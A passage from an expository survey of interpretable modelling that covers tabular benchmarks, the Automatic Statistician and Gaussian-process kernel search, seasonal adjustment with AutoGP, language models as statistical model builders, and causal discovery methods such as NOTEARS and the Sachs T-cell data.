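Rudin also makes the stronger claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". Comparisons from 2026 partly support her general position but go against this claim.

The favourable evidence comes from *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026), which compares six methods on 40 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that Caruana used for pneumonia, had a mean AUC of 0.919. LightGBM, a popular program that adds up many decision trees, had 0.917. Sixteen of the tasks used artificial data, and on the 24 that used real data LightGBM was ahead by 0.909 to 0.908. Both comparisons put the two methods practically level.

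However, the additive models in this comparison contain an average of 3,273 separate table entries, so they can be read as graphs but are not short. Three more compact methods, with 120 to 131 rules or terms each, had mean AUCs of about 0.90 on the real tasks. Making the models compact lowered mean AUC by roughly 0.01.

Results on individual datasets differ more. All six methods scored between 0.728 and 0.731 on the COMPAS data. On a heart-disease dataset with only 303 patients, the additive model beat LightGBM by 0.895 to 0.879, while on a dataset of speech sounds it lost by 0.926 to 0.961. This fits Rudin's account if speech sounds are less noisy than human behaviour. Wine ratings fit it less well, because taste is presumably noisy, yet LightGBM won by 0.910 to 0.857.

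Krishnamoorthy did not test pretrained tabular models, which now lead the main benchmarks. One of them, TabPFN from the company Prior Labs, is a large neural network pretrained on artificial tables. The model takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without any further training. The latest version, described in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), has 220 million parameters.

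The usual test is the benchmark from *TabArena* (2025). According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its 51 datasets come from a pool of 1,053 and are meant to represent real-world tables. The benchmark rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess. A difference in Elo represents the chance that one method beats another on the same test data (*Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, 2026). A lead of 400 points corresponds to about ten wins for every loss. The table shows some of the ratings at the end of October 2026, as given in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). "Tuned" methods were tried with many settings, and "ensembled" ones combine several of the resulting models.

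| Method | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

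These ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 would beat the additive model about 97% of the time and LightGBM would beat it about 71% of the time. The additive model does worst on regression (predicting a quantity such as a price). Its rating also overstates how well a readable model performs, because it is for a combination of several models, which is harder to read than one. A single additive model with default settings has a rating of 1,191.

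Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much, but Cheng and colleagues also report how far each method falls short of the best one on each dataset. On average, the best method's error is 21% lower than the additive model's and 8% lower than TabPFN-3.5's. If we measure error as 1 − AUC, a 21% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.92. This gain is modest but larger than the differences in Krishnamoorthy's averages.

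Simple models therefore do lose some accuracy on typical tables today. The evidence looked better for Rudin in June 2025, when LightGBM was only 37 points behind the leading method on one leaderboard in *TabArena*. By October 2026 the gap was 547 points. This suggests that near-best models are plentiful on fewer tables than Rudin supposed. It does not refute the mathematical argument, which applies only where such models are plentiful. Even when a table has a large Rashomon set of trees, a model of another kind may be better, because the trees in the set are compared only with the best tree.

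The benchmark leaves out rule lists and single small trees, so it does not measure how much worse a four-line model would perform. Its datasets are also relatively easy for pretrained models. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that conventional neural networks, after tuning and ensembling, still do better on very large tables and when the test cases come from a later period or a new group, such as another hospital. A court would use its model on new defendants in later years, but the conventional networks that do best in such tests are not readable either.

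### Choosing among many good models

If a dataset allows many good trees, users can pick one that meets goals they did not build into the search, such as having similar error rates for different racial groups or avoiding a particular input. To do so, they need a list of the good models. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends the CORELS search to find every near-best rule list, and a program called TreeFARMS does the same for trees. Arslan and colleagues' program, SORTD, is up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS and lists the trees from best to worst, so users can stop when they have enough.

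Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, gain more speed by no longer guaranteeing a complete list. For each possible split, their program PRAXIS quickly builds a good, though not necessarily optimal, tree on each side. If the combined score of the two trees exceeds the limit, it discards the split. This can lose a few valid trees, but PRAXIS found more than 98% of all valid trees on average in every dataset where the researchers could check. On COMPAS data, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds, SORTD took 7 and TreeFARMS took 65. On a dataset with 472 inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTD took more than 34 hours.

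When many models are equally accurate, they can disagree about the same defendant, so a person's risk rating may depend on which model a developer happened to choose.

Hsu and colleagues study attacks on the models. A short rule list is easy to manipulate. Under the Florida rules, changing a 30-year-old's record from four prior offences to three changes the prediction of reoffending from yes to no. They prove that someone who can alter a few inputs per case can greatly increase a short rule list's error, unless the data is very unbalanced. An institution that has many good models can respond by switching to one without that weakness, which requires no new training.

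But each additional published model reveals more about the people in the training data. One small tree reveals little, because the information it can leak grows roughly in proportion to its number of leaves. When Hsu and colleagues tested collections of trees on COMPAS data, the more varied collections were more accurate under attack, but they also let an attacker reconstruct the training records more closely. Publishing every good model for public scrutiny would therefore reduce privacy.

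### Scorecards and the records behind them

A scorecard is even easier to use than a tree, because users only add a few whole numbers. Angelino and colleagues describe one that Goel and colleagues proposed to help New York police decide whom to search for weapons. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge, and one for the sights and sounds of criminal activity. Officers compare the total with a fixed threshold. Rudin says well-optimised scorecards can match complex models in many applications.

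Some scorecards are in regular use. Hospitals use the Pneumonia Severity Index, and the criminal justice system uses the Public Safety Assessment, a score from the Arnold Foundation with a public formula and only nine factors. Angelino and colleagues report that people have still miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment in serious criminal cases, which led to a lawsuit. They expect more errors from COMPAS, which has over 14 times as many questions, and they suggest calculating scores automatically from electronic records.

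Automatic calculation would not correct the records. The Florida data records new charges rather than new crimes, so a person who reoffends without the police finding out counts as not having reoffended. Records of prior offences come from the same justice system, so people in over-policed neighbourhoods, as in Lipton's example, accumulate more recorded offences and more new charges for the same behaviour. The rule about more than three prior offences will look accurate in testing, as the asthma rule did, because the test data contains the same distortion.

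When Angelino and colleagues gave CORELS information about race, none of the optimal lists used it. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 recorded past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest these differences could explain ProPublica's findings. They say their analysis does not necessarily show that COMPAS is racially biased, as long as age and criminal history are acceptable inputs.

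Whether it is acceptable to use criminal history depends on how much of the difference between 4.4 and 2.6 comes from behaviour and how much from policing. The rule list does not show this, but a defence lawyer can use it to see that the third rule produced a client's rating, and can then challenge the record behind it.

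## The Automatic Statistician: finding and describing structure in time series

The Automatic Statistician is a program that chooses the form of its model and then writes a report in English about what it has found. Caruana's team and Angelino and colleagues had instead chosen the form in advance, a sum of curves for the former and a list of rules for the latter. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues built the program for time series and described it in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (2014). They hoped it would make methods that normally need an expert available to more people.

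One example is the monthly number of passengers on international flights from 1949 to 1960, a series of 144 figures. The numbers rise over the years and peak every summer, and the gap between summer and winter widens. These patterns are easy to see on a graph, but finding a model that expresses them and gives sensible forecasts takes more skill.

### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it determines which curves are likely before we see any passenger figures. A curve's values at any finite set of dates follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function and a kernel determine that distribution. Researchers usually set the mean to zero, which leaves the kernel k(x, x′), the covariance between the curve's values at times x and x′. If the covariance is high, a curve that is high at one time is probably high at the other.

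The kernel for smooth functions, called the squared exponential or SE, is

SE(x, x′) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ sets how far the curve typically gets from zero, and ℓ sets how quickly it changes. With σ = 1 and ℓ = 12 months, the correlation is 0.997 for values a month apart, 0.61 for a year and 0.01 for three years. Such a curve changes little from one month to the next, but its values several years apart are almost unrelated.

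The periodic kernel (PER) depends only on the position within a cycle. If the period is a year, every January has the same value. The linear kernel (LIN) produces straight lines, and the constant kernel (C) produces flat ones. The white-noise kernel (WN) has zero covariance between different times, so each value is independent of the rest.

Given data, the program keeps the curves that pass close enough to it. Their average is the forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. An exact formula gives both, so the program need not draw any curves. Beyond the last data point, the forecast depends heavily on the kernel. With a smooth kernel it soon drifts back to zero, while with a periodic kernel it repeats the cycle forever. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) shows the difference on carbon dioxide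 measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. A smooth kernel fits the past well but forecasts badly, and the forecasts improve once the model includes a yearly cycle.

A formula is a valid kernel only if it never implies a negative variance. Sums and products of kernels always meet this condition, so simple kernels can be combined into more complex ones. The sum of two kernels describes the sum of two independent functions, so LIN + PER describes a straight trend with a cycle added to it.

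When two kernels are multiplied, two times are similar under the product only if they are similar under both kernels. For example, multiplying a yearly PER by an SE with ℓ = 5 years gives a correlation of 0.98 between one January and the next, but only 0.14 between Januaries ten years apart. This describes a cycle that hardly changes from year to year but looks quite different after a decade. Multiplying by LIN has the same effect as multiplying the function itself by a straight line, so PER × LIN is a cycle whose swings grow steadily, and WN × LIN is noise that grows steadily.

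### Searching for a structure

Duvenaud and colleagues turned these operations into a grammar, a set of rules for building long expressions from short ones. At each step, their program can add a base kernel to any part of the current expression, multiply any part by a base kernel, or replace one base kernel with another. Lloyd and colleagues added changepoints, which switch from one kernel to another at some date.

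The search starts from white noise alone. The program tries every permitted change and adjusts the numbers in each new expression to fit the data. It runs each fit from ten random starting points, because a fit can get stuck, for example on a period of two years when the true period is one year. It then keeps the expression with the best score and repeats the process. Like CART, the search is greedy, so it can miss a good structure if the first step towards it scores badly.

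The score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC(M) = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log n

Here p(D | M) is the likelihood of the data D under the model M, |M| is the number of parameters in the kernel, and n is the number of data points. Lower scores are better. The airline series has 144 points and log 144 = 4.97, so each extra parameter adds 4.97 to the second term. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it raises the log likelihood by more than about 2.5, which means making the data more than 12 times as likely. A periodic component has three parameters (its size, its period and how smooth it is within each cycle), so it must raise the log likelihood by more than about 7.5. When Lloyd and colleagues tried the search without a penalty, it overfitted.

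Duvenaud and colleagues also checked whether the search could recover a structure they already knew. They generated 300 artificial data points from each of several kernels and added noise. With the least noise, the search found all the relevant structure in every case but one, though it sometimes added an extra linear term. With more noise, it generally returned a simpler structure. Haufe and colleagues later called for this kind of test on artificial data.

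### From kernels to sentences

The search can produce a kernel expression with nested brackets. The program first multiplies out the brackets, so that the kernel becomes a sum of products. Each product then represents a separate function, which the program can describe on its own. Some products can be simplified. For example, SE × WN is still white noise, because SE weakens the correlation between different times and white noise has none.

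Within each product, one kernel supplies the noun and the others supply modifiers:

| Kernel | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| PER | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| SE | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| LIN | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| WN | uncorrelated noise | (always the noun) |
| C | constant | (absorbed into the other kernels) |
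| Changepoint | (normally a modifier) | which applies until, or from, a date |

If PER is present, it is always the noun. Otherwise the noun is WN, SE or C if one of them is present, and LIN if none is. The program also fills in fitted numbers, such as the period, and shortens the description of SE × PER to "an approximately periodic function".

For the airline series, the search found

LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN

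The report presents the components in order of usefulness, adding at each step the one that most reduces the error on held-out data.

| Component | Description | Variance explained so far | Cut in held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | Linear increase | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| SE × PER × LIN | Roughly yearly cycle with linearly growing amplitude | 98.5% | 63.4% |
| SE | Smooth function | 99.8% | 26.8% |
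| WN × LIN | Noise with linearly growing standard deviation | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The first two descriptions match what a person sees on the graph. The reader learns very little from the third, although the component it describes removes more than a quarter of the remaining error. The figure reaches 100% at the end only because the noise term absorbs whatever the other components leave over. The generated text includes a warning that components after the third may be noise or artefacts of the search.

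The second example is the sun's yearly energy output from 1610 to 2011. The program found eight components, and the first four explain 92.3% of the variation. One is a 10.8-year cycle that stops in 1643 and resumes in 1716, and another is a constant that applies only between those dates. Astronomers know the cycle as the roughly 11-year solar cycle and the gap as the Maunder minimum, a period from 1645 to 1715 when sunspots were extremely rare.

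This apparent discovery depended on what the researchers had put into the grammar. The 2013 version had no changepoints, and Duvenaud and colleagues reported that none of its models could describe the quiet period concisely. The 2014 version found the quiet period after Lloyd and colleagues added a way to express such gaps.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Lloyd and colleagues tested forecasts on 13 series, fitting each method to the first 90% of a series and predicting the rest. They ran two versions of their own system. The second multiplies out the brackets during the search, so BIC penalises every separate component and the reports are shorter. The table gives each method's error as a multiple of the lowest error on that series.

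| Method | Airline series | Median of 13 series |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Statistician, accurate version | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| Automatic Statistician, readable version | 2.10 | 1.45 |
| Spectral mixture kernel | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Trends, cycles and noise added together | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Eureqa | 3.24 | 2.23 |
| Linear regression | 4.94 | 3.19 |

Both versions did well overall, but making the reports more readable nearly doubled the error on the airline series. The spectral mixture kernel did best on that series. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the Barcelona workshop's organisers, had introduced it with a colleague in 2013. It can approximate any kernel that depends only on the distance between two times, but its parts cannot be described in phrases like those above.

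Eureqa is a commercial program that searches for a formula for the data itself. For the airline series, it found a straight line plus a cosine wave whose height grows along an S-shaped curve. The formula is as compact as the English report and captures the same two main features, but it forces the yearly cycle to be a pure cosine wave and does not model the growing noise. Its formula for the solar data misses both the 11-year cycle and the Maunder minimum.

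Lloyd and colleagues did not compare the system with the methods forecasters normally use, which predict each value from the ones before it, because those are a different type of model. The results therefore support the system as a way of fitting curves, but they do not show that it forecast well by the standards of the time.

### Keeping several structures

A greedy search ends with one structure, and the forecast does not account for the chance that this structure is wrong. In *Probabilistic structure discovery in time series data*, Janz, Paige and colleagues (2016) fitted models to the Mauna Loa record up to 1983 and predicted carbon dioxide levels up to 2000. The single best model gave a range that was too narrow. Averaging over several plausible structures gave a more realistic range, though they show this only as a graph for one series.

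*Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023) made such averaging practical with a program called AutoGP. The program attaches probabilities to the grammar's rules, which makes short expressions more likely than long ones before any data arrives. It draws a set of candidate models from this distribution, 48 in the speed tests, and feeds them the series in batches. After each batch, it gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the new points well. When the weights become too uneven, it copies high-weight candidates and drops low-weight ones. It then proposes random changes to each candidate's structure, such as replacing part of the expression or attaching a new piece. It uses a probability rule to accept or reject each change, so that the set approximates the posterior, the distribution over structures given the data.

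Readers can use the result to answer questions that they could not answer with a single model. If candidates with 90% of the total weight contain a periodic kernel, the estimated probability that the series has a cycle is 90%. In one illustration, some candidates at first have a cycle of constant size and others have one that grows with the trend. As more data arrives, the candidates converge on the growing cycle. Readers can see how uncertain the structure is, but they have to take in several structures instead of one.

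In the speed tests on eight series, the greedy search matched AutoGP's accuracy on three and was less accurate on five. AutoGP reached a given accuracy 10 to 100 times faster than earlier programs on many of the series. Saad and colleagues then compared AutoGP with common forecasting methods and two neural networks on 1,428 monthly economic series from a standard benchmark. AutoGP had the lowest average error on all three measures and took about 35 seconds per series. They ran every method ten times and reported the best result, so a user who runs a program once should expect somewhat larger errors.

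Long series remain a problem because the exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling the length of a series multiplies the time by eight. Saad and colleagues suggest that going beyond about 10,000 points would require approximations.

### Taking the seasons out of economic statistics

Government statisticians need this kind of decomposition because employment and shop sales change so much with the seasons that analysts cannot see a recession coming without first removing the yearly pattern. Most governments do this with a program called X-13ARIMA-SEATS, or X-13. It gives a single estimate of the seasonal component, which agencies revise as later data arrives.

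*Probabilistic Seasonality* (Saad and Walker, 2026) extends AutoGP to this task. The program multiplies out each candidate kernel and assigns every product that contains a periodic kernel to the seasonal part. Saad and Walker compared it with X-13 on eight American series, forecasting the next twelve months from every December between 2000 and 2023. AutoGP's point forecasts had lower errors on six series. The largest gain was for the number of homes on which building had started, where AutoGP's typical error was about 12% and X-13's was 16%. AutoGP's 95% ranges scored better on seven series, by 33% for core consumer prices (which leave out food and energy) and 24% for retail sales. With so few forecasts to compare, most of the individual gains are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

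X-13 forecast clothing prices more accurately on both measures and left less seasonal variation in seven of the eight series, though the differences were small.

The more worrying result comes from simulations. Saad and Walker generated artificial series modelled on the airline data, so they knew the true seasonal component. With twelve years of data, AutoGP recovered that component better than X-13 at ten of the twelve forecast distances. With six years, X-13 was significantly better at ten of the twelve, yet AutoGP still generally forecast the whole series better. AutoGP had spread the seasonal movement across other kinds of kernel, which made the individual components wrong without harming the overall forecast. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model's components are correct. With only three years of data, AutoGP gave almost no probability to a yearly cycle, although every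 series had one.

The probabilities were useful when the pandemic struck in spring 2020. X-13's estimate of the seasonal effect in the first month of the shock kept changing, and for employment the largest revision came 37 months later. Saad and Walker had AutoGP simulate the next six months of data many times and record how much its estimate of the seasonal effect would change. Within three months of the shock, this measure was unusually high for all eight series, so a statistician would have known to treat the adjusted figures with caution. The warning was too mild at first. In the month of the shock, only two of the eight actual revisions to AutoGP's estimates fell inside its 90% ranges, and over the first seven months 40 of 56 did.

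### Language models as model builders

All these programs can find only what their grammar can express. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, asked whether a language model could take over the statistician's role. Their system gives a plot of the data to GPT-4V, released in 2023, and asks it to propose a statistical model as a short program. Ordinary software fits the proposed model, a second language model comments on the fit, and the cycle repeats.

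They first restricted it to combining kernels, and it roughly matched the greedy search on six series. Its error was lower on the airline data (0.07 against 0.19) and higher on Australian beer sales (0.22 against 0.06), and the two methods were within 0.04 of each other on the other four. The spectral mixture kernel had a lower error than both on four of the six series.

Li and colleagues then let the system write any statistical model, and found that the labels on the data influenced its choices. When the labels showed that one dataset contained counts of peregrine falcons, the system proposed logistic growth, a textbook model in which a population rises until it reaches a limit. That model cannot reproduce the falcons' initial decline. Without the labels, the system chose a polynomial, which fitted the data better. However, the polynomial's coefficients lack the biological meaning of a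 growth model's parameters, such as the largest population the habitat can support. In a simulated version of a dataset on deaths after heart surgery, removing the labels made the results much worse.

In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) let language models write entirely new kernels as code. Most arbitrary formulas are not valid kernels, and testing them on sample data is unreliable. Between 22% and 58% of freely written kernels that passed a first numerical check failed when the researchers changed the scale of the data or the number of inputs. The language model therefore writes only one component, such as a transformation of the inputs, and fixed code turns it into a kernel that is guaranteed to be valid.

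To measure the value of this freedom, they reran the search but allowed it only to combine known kernels. The freer search won 11 of 12 paired comparisons, with about 8% less error on held-out mathematical test functions. The gain was less clear for time series. The kernel it chose for greenhouse gas records only matched AutoGP on the data used for selection.

That kernel contains a set of slow waves, each of which the 2014 rules would describe as "a periodic function". Suwandi and colleagues found that the waves serve as gradual trends, because they are too slow to complete a useful cycle. No fixed table can supply the right noun for code that nobody has seen before, so a person has to study each program to work out what it does.

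This is possible because the programs are short. In a kernel that predicts blood sugar in simulated patients with diabetes, the researchers identified a delayed response to meals and an insulin effect lasting about two hours. Removing either one eliminated the kernel's advantage. This test is better evidence for a description than a phrase from a table, but an expert has to do the work again for every new kernel.

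### What the descriptions mean to a reader

The sentences in the 2014 reports follow from the kernel by fixed rules, so they are faithful to the model in a way that few explanations are. They still depend on choices that the data do not determine. PER × LIN could equally well be described as "a linear function modulated by a periodic function", which would make the trend sound like the main feature. Lloyd and colleagues say they chose the order of the nouns by their "best judgement" and suggest learning such choices from expert statisticians.

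Even the list of components is partly a convention. Suppose the periodic kernel contains a constant c, so that PER = PER′ + c. Then

LIN × PER = LIN × PER′ + c LIN

The two sides are the same model and make identical forecasts, but the left describes a growing cycle with no separate trend, while the right describes a growing cycle plus a straight-line trend. Lloyd and colleagues removed the constant from their periodic kernel, partly to avoid such extra components in the reports. Saad and Walker instead subtract the average of the seasonal component over a chosen period, and they accept that no method can identify a unique seasonal component from the data alone.

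There is some evidence that people find this way of dividing up a curve natural. In a study by Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016), people who were shown different continuations of a curve preferred those built by combining simple kernels. They also judged such curves to be more predictable.

Schulz, Quiroga and Gershman (2020), in *Communicating Compositional Patterns*, point out that researchers often assume people understand the reports, although nobody had established that compositional patterns are easier to communicate. In their experiment, 31 people looked at curves for ten seconds each and described them from memory. Half of the curves came from combined kernels and half from spectral mixtures. Another 49 people tried to redraw the curves from the best descriptions, and 104 others rated the drawings from 0 to 100. The drawings of curves from combined kernels were more accurate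 and received an average rating of about 40, compared with 33 for the others.

The advantage is modest, and the descriptions came from people, who used words such as "mountain", "valley" and "repeat". Schulz and colleagues did not test the program's own sentences. A reader who doesn't know what "linearly varying amplitude" means may learn less from the airline report than from the graph beside it.

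Even a reader who understands the report learns nothing from it about causes. The report describes the period and growing size of the yearly cycle in air travel, but school holidays, the weather and airline timetables could all produce the same curve, and the passenger totals alone are not enough to separate their effects.

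## Learning causal networks from cell data

Cell biologists can block one molecule in a cell and see which others change, whereas researchers studying past air travel can't rerun history. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, combined such experiments with structure learning to work out which molecules affect which inside human immune cells.

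Sachs and colleagues studied T cells, a type of white blood cell. Signals travel through these cells along chains of molecules, often because one protein attaches a phosphate group to the next. Biologists had spent about two decades mapping these chains, usually a few molecules at a time. Sachs and colleagues measured 11 molecules at once in each of thousands of cells. Most were proteins carrying a phosphate group, and two were fats in the cell membrane. Two of the nine experimental conditions only stimulated the cells in a general way, while the other seven included a chemical that activates or inhibits a particular target. The program that inferred the network had no information about the connections biologists already knew.

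### Causal graphs and the direction of arrows

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Its standard form is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Sachs and colleagues used a Bayesian network, which adds to the graph a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes.

The arrows missing from the graph matter as much as those present. In T cells, the protein Raf activates Mek, and Mek activates Erk. Raf and Erk are correlated, but once we know Mek, Raf provides no further information about Erk, so the graph needs no arrow between them. Most pairs of the 11 molecules are correlated, so a diagram of correlations would have linked nearly every molecule to every other. If nobody had measured Mek, however, the graph would contain an arrow directly from Raf to Erk. Similarly, asthma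 appeared to benefit patients in the pneumonia records, probably because it led to fast treatment that the analysis did not include.

Observational data often cannot show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X has a normal distribution with variance 1 and causes Y, with Y = 2X + noise, where the noise is also normal with variance 1. Y then has variance 4 + 1 = 5. If instead Y causes X, with X = 0.4Y + noise and a noise variance of 0.2, the joint distribution of X and Y can be the same, so more observational data would not distinguish the two systems. An experiment would, because if X causes Y, blocking X changes Y but blocking Y does not change X.

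A third variable sometimes reveals the direction of causation without an experiment. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are correlated, but that the correlation disappears among cases with the same Y. The graph X → Y ← Z implies that X and Z are uncorrelated overall but become correlated among cases with the same Y. For example, suppose two people set their switches independently, and either switch can turn on the same lamp. If the lamp is on and the first switch is off, the second must be on. A program that finds this pattern can orient both arrows, but it may have to leave others without a direction because several graphs fit the data equally well. Such a group is called a Markov equivalence class.

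### What the T-cell network got right

The program searched for a network by changing one arrow at a time and keeping changes that improved a score. The score rewarded fit and penalised complexity, as in the Automatic Statistician's search over kernels. Sachs and colleagues then took 500 high-scoring networks and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them, a threshold that *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls arbitrary.

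The final network had 17 arrows. Fifteen matched well-established connections, though one of these pointed the wrong way. The other two had appeared in at least one earlier publication. The program missed three well-established connections, and Sachs and colleagues suspect this was because of feedback loops, which a graph without loops cannot represent.

Sachs and colleagues then tested one of the less familiar arrows, from Erk to a protein called Akt, which other researchers had reported in colon cancer cells. None of the chemicals in the original experiments acted directly on Erk, so the arrow predicted the result of a new experiment. When they suppressed one form of Erk, phosphorylated Akt fell to about its level in unstimulated cells. A third protein, PKA, is correlated with Erk, so someone relying on correlations alone would have expected it to change too. The network has no arrow from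 Erk to PKA, and PKA did not change significantly. Suppressing a second form of Erk had no effect on Akt, so the arrow holds for only one of the two forms, which the original measurements had not distinguished.

The interventions and the large number of cells both contributed to this result. With 1,200 cells and no interventions, the program found only 10 links and could not determine the direction of any of them. With interventions but only 420 cells, it made 11 more errors than with the full set of 5,400. Replacing single cells with averages over many cells, as older laboratory methods do, added five more errors.

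The data became a standard test because they are real, include interventions and come with an accepted network to check results against. *Causal Learning From Predictive Modeling for Observational Data* says it uses them because the network is known, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2026) still describes them as one of the most comprehensive benchmarks. But the network is less certain than a benchmark requires. The first paper uses a version with 18 arrows and the second uses one with 20. The 2026 paper also lists several disputes about the data. The chemicals may have acted on more than their intended targets, unmeasured molecules may affect several of the measured ones, and some measurements disagree with the accepted network.

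It is also unclear whether the interventions help. *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* applied another Bayesian method to these data and found that adding the cells with interventions did not improve the method's accuracy. The paper attributes this to the way the chemicals act on their targets.

### Three ways to search for a graph

Eleven variables allow more than 10²² graphs without loops, so a program cannot score them all. Researchers have developed three main ways to avoid scoring every graph.

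The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if tests show that the two variables are independent, either outright or among cases with the same values of one or more other variables. It then gives the remaining links a direction where it can, using patterns like the two switches and the lamp. PC assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that an independence in the data reflects a missing arrow and not two effects that cancel out.

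Greedy equivalence search (GES) scores each candidate graph, for example with the Bayesian information criterion. It moves between equivalence classes, so it avoids comparing graphs that are indistinguishable given the data. It first adds links until the score stops improving, then removes those that no longer help. An extension called GIES also uses data from interventions.

NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, turns the search into a problem of adjusting numbers gradually. Let W be a table in which the entry Wij is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j, with zero for no arrow. NOTEARS looks for the W that minimises

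(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |Wij|, subject to h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0

Here X is the data, with n rows and d variables. The first term is the squared error when each variable is predicted from its causes, and the second is a penalty that keeps the number of arrows small. The condition h(W) = 0 rules out loops. W∘W squares every entry of W, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel. The matrix exponential e^(W∘W) is a weighted sum of powers of W∘W, and the diagonal of the k-th power adds up the strengths of all routes that return to their starting point in k steps. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal of the exponential, which equals d if there are no loops and is larger otherwise.

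If an arrow of strength a runs from X to Y and one of strength b runs back, h = 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero. With a = 2 and b = 0.4, h is about 0.67, so the program has to weaken one of the arrows until its strength is zero. Because h changes smoothly, standard optimisation software can find all the arrows at once instead of trying them one by one.

### The clue in the variances

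NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs very accurately, even when the simulations did not match its assumptions. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced much of this success to an artifact of how researchers generate test data.

The example of X and Y = 2X + noise illustrates the problem. NOTEARS adds up the squared errors for both variables. If the arrow runs from X to Y, nothing predicts X, so X contributes its full variance of 1, and Y contributes only the variance of its noise, also 1. If the arrow runs the other way, Y contributes its full variance of 5, and X contributes only the 0.2 of its variance that Y doesn't explain. The table gives the totals on three measurement scales, leaving out the penalty for arrows.

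| Scale | Error with X → Y | Error with Y → X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | X → Y (correct) |
| Both variables standardised to variance 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | Tie |
| X in units one-tenth the size | 100 + 1 = 101 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Y → X (wrong) |

On the original scale, sorting the variables by variance would have given the right answer without any causal reasoning. Standardising the variables removes the differences in variance, and switching X from centimetres to millimetres reverses the inferred arrow.

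Variance tends to increase from cause to effect in simulated data because each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in simulations with typical settings.

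They built a deliberately simple method that sorts variables by variance, then uses regression to predict each one from those before it. It matched the best results on these benchmarks. When they standardised the data, NOTEARS and a related method called GOLEM recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. On the real data they analysed, no algorithm was consistently best, with or without standardising. Standardising does not fully fix the benchmarks, because the simulations also leave a pattern in the covariances that a method could exploit.

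The variance order could be real evidence of causal order if researchers knew that their units suited the system, but they rarely do. Measuring the variables in the same unit is not enough. For example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the player's distance may vary more than the size of the miss, even when both are measured in centimetres.

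### Tests on real genes

Biologists can now use CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to turn down hundreds of genes, typically one per cell, and then measure the activity of the other genes in each cell. This gives them far more interventions than Sachs and colleagues had. They aim to learn a gene regulatory network, a graph of which genes control which.

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark with more than 400,000 measurements under interventions. The true network is unknown, so the benchmark scores a predicted arrow from gene A to gene B partly by how much B's activity shifts when an experimenter reduces A's. Methods based on causal theory did no better than other methods. Those that used the interventions also failed to outperform those that ignored them, although theory and earlier tests on synthetic data had suggested they would.

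*geneRNIB* (Nourisa, Passemiers and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on five datasets, using eight measures of quality. Simple models with few assumptions often did better than more complex ones. The benchmark's documentation lists plain correlation between genes as one of the controls used to interpret the other scores.

These scores unfairly favour simple methods. If gene A controls B and B controls C, turning down A also shifts C. An arrow directly from A to C would be wrong, but it would score well. A causal method that correctly leaves it out gets no credit.

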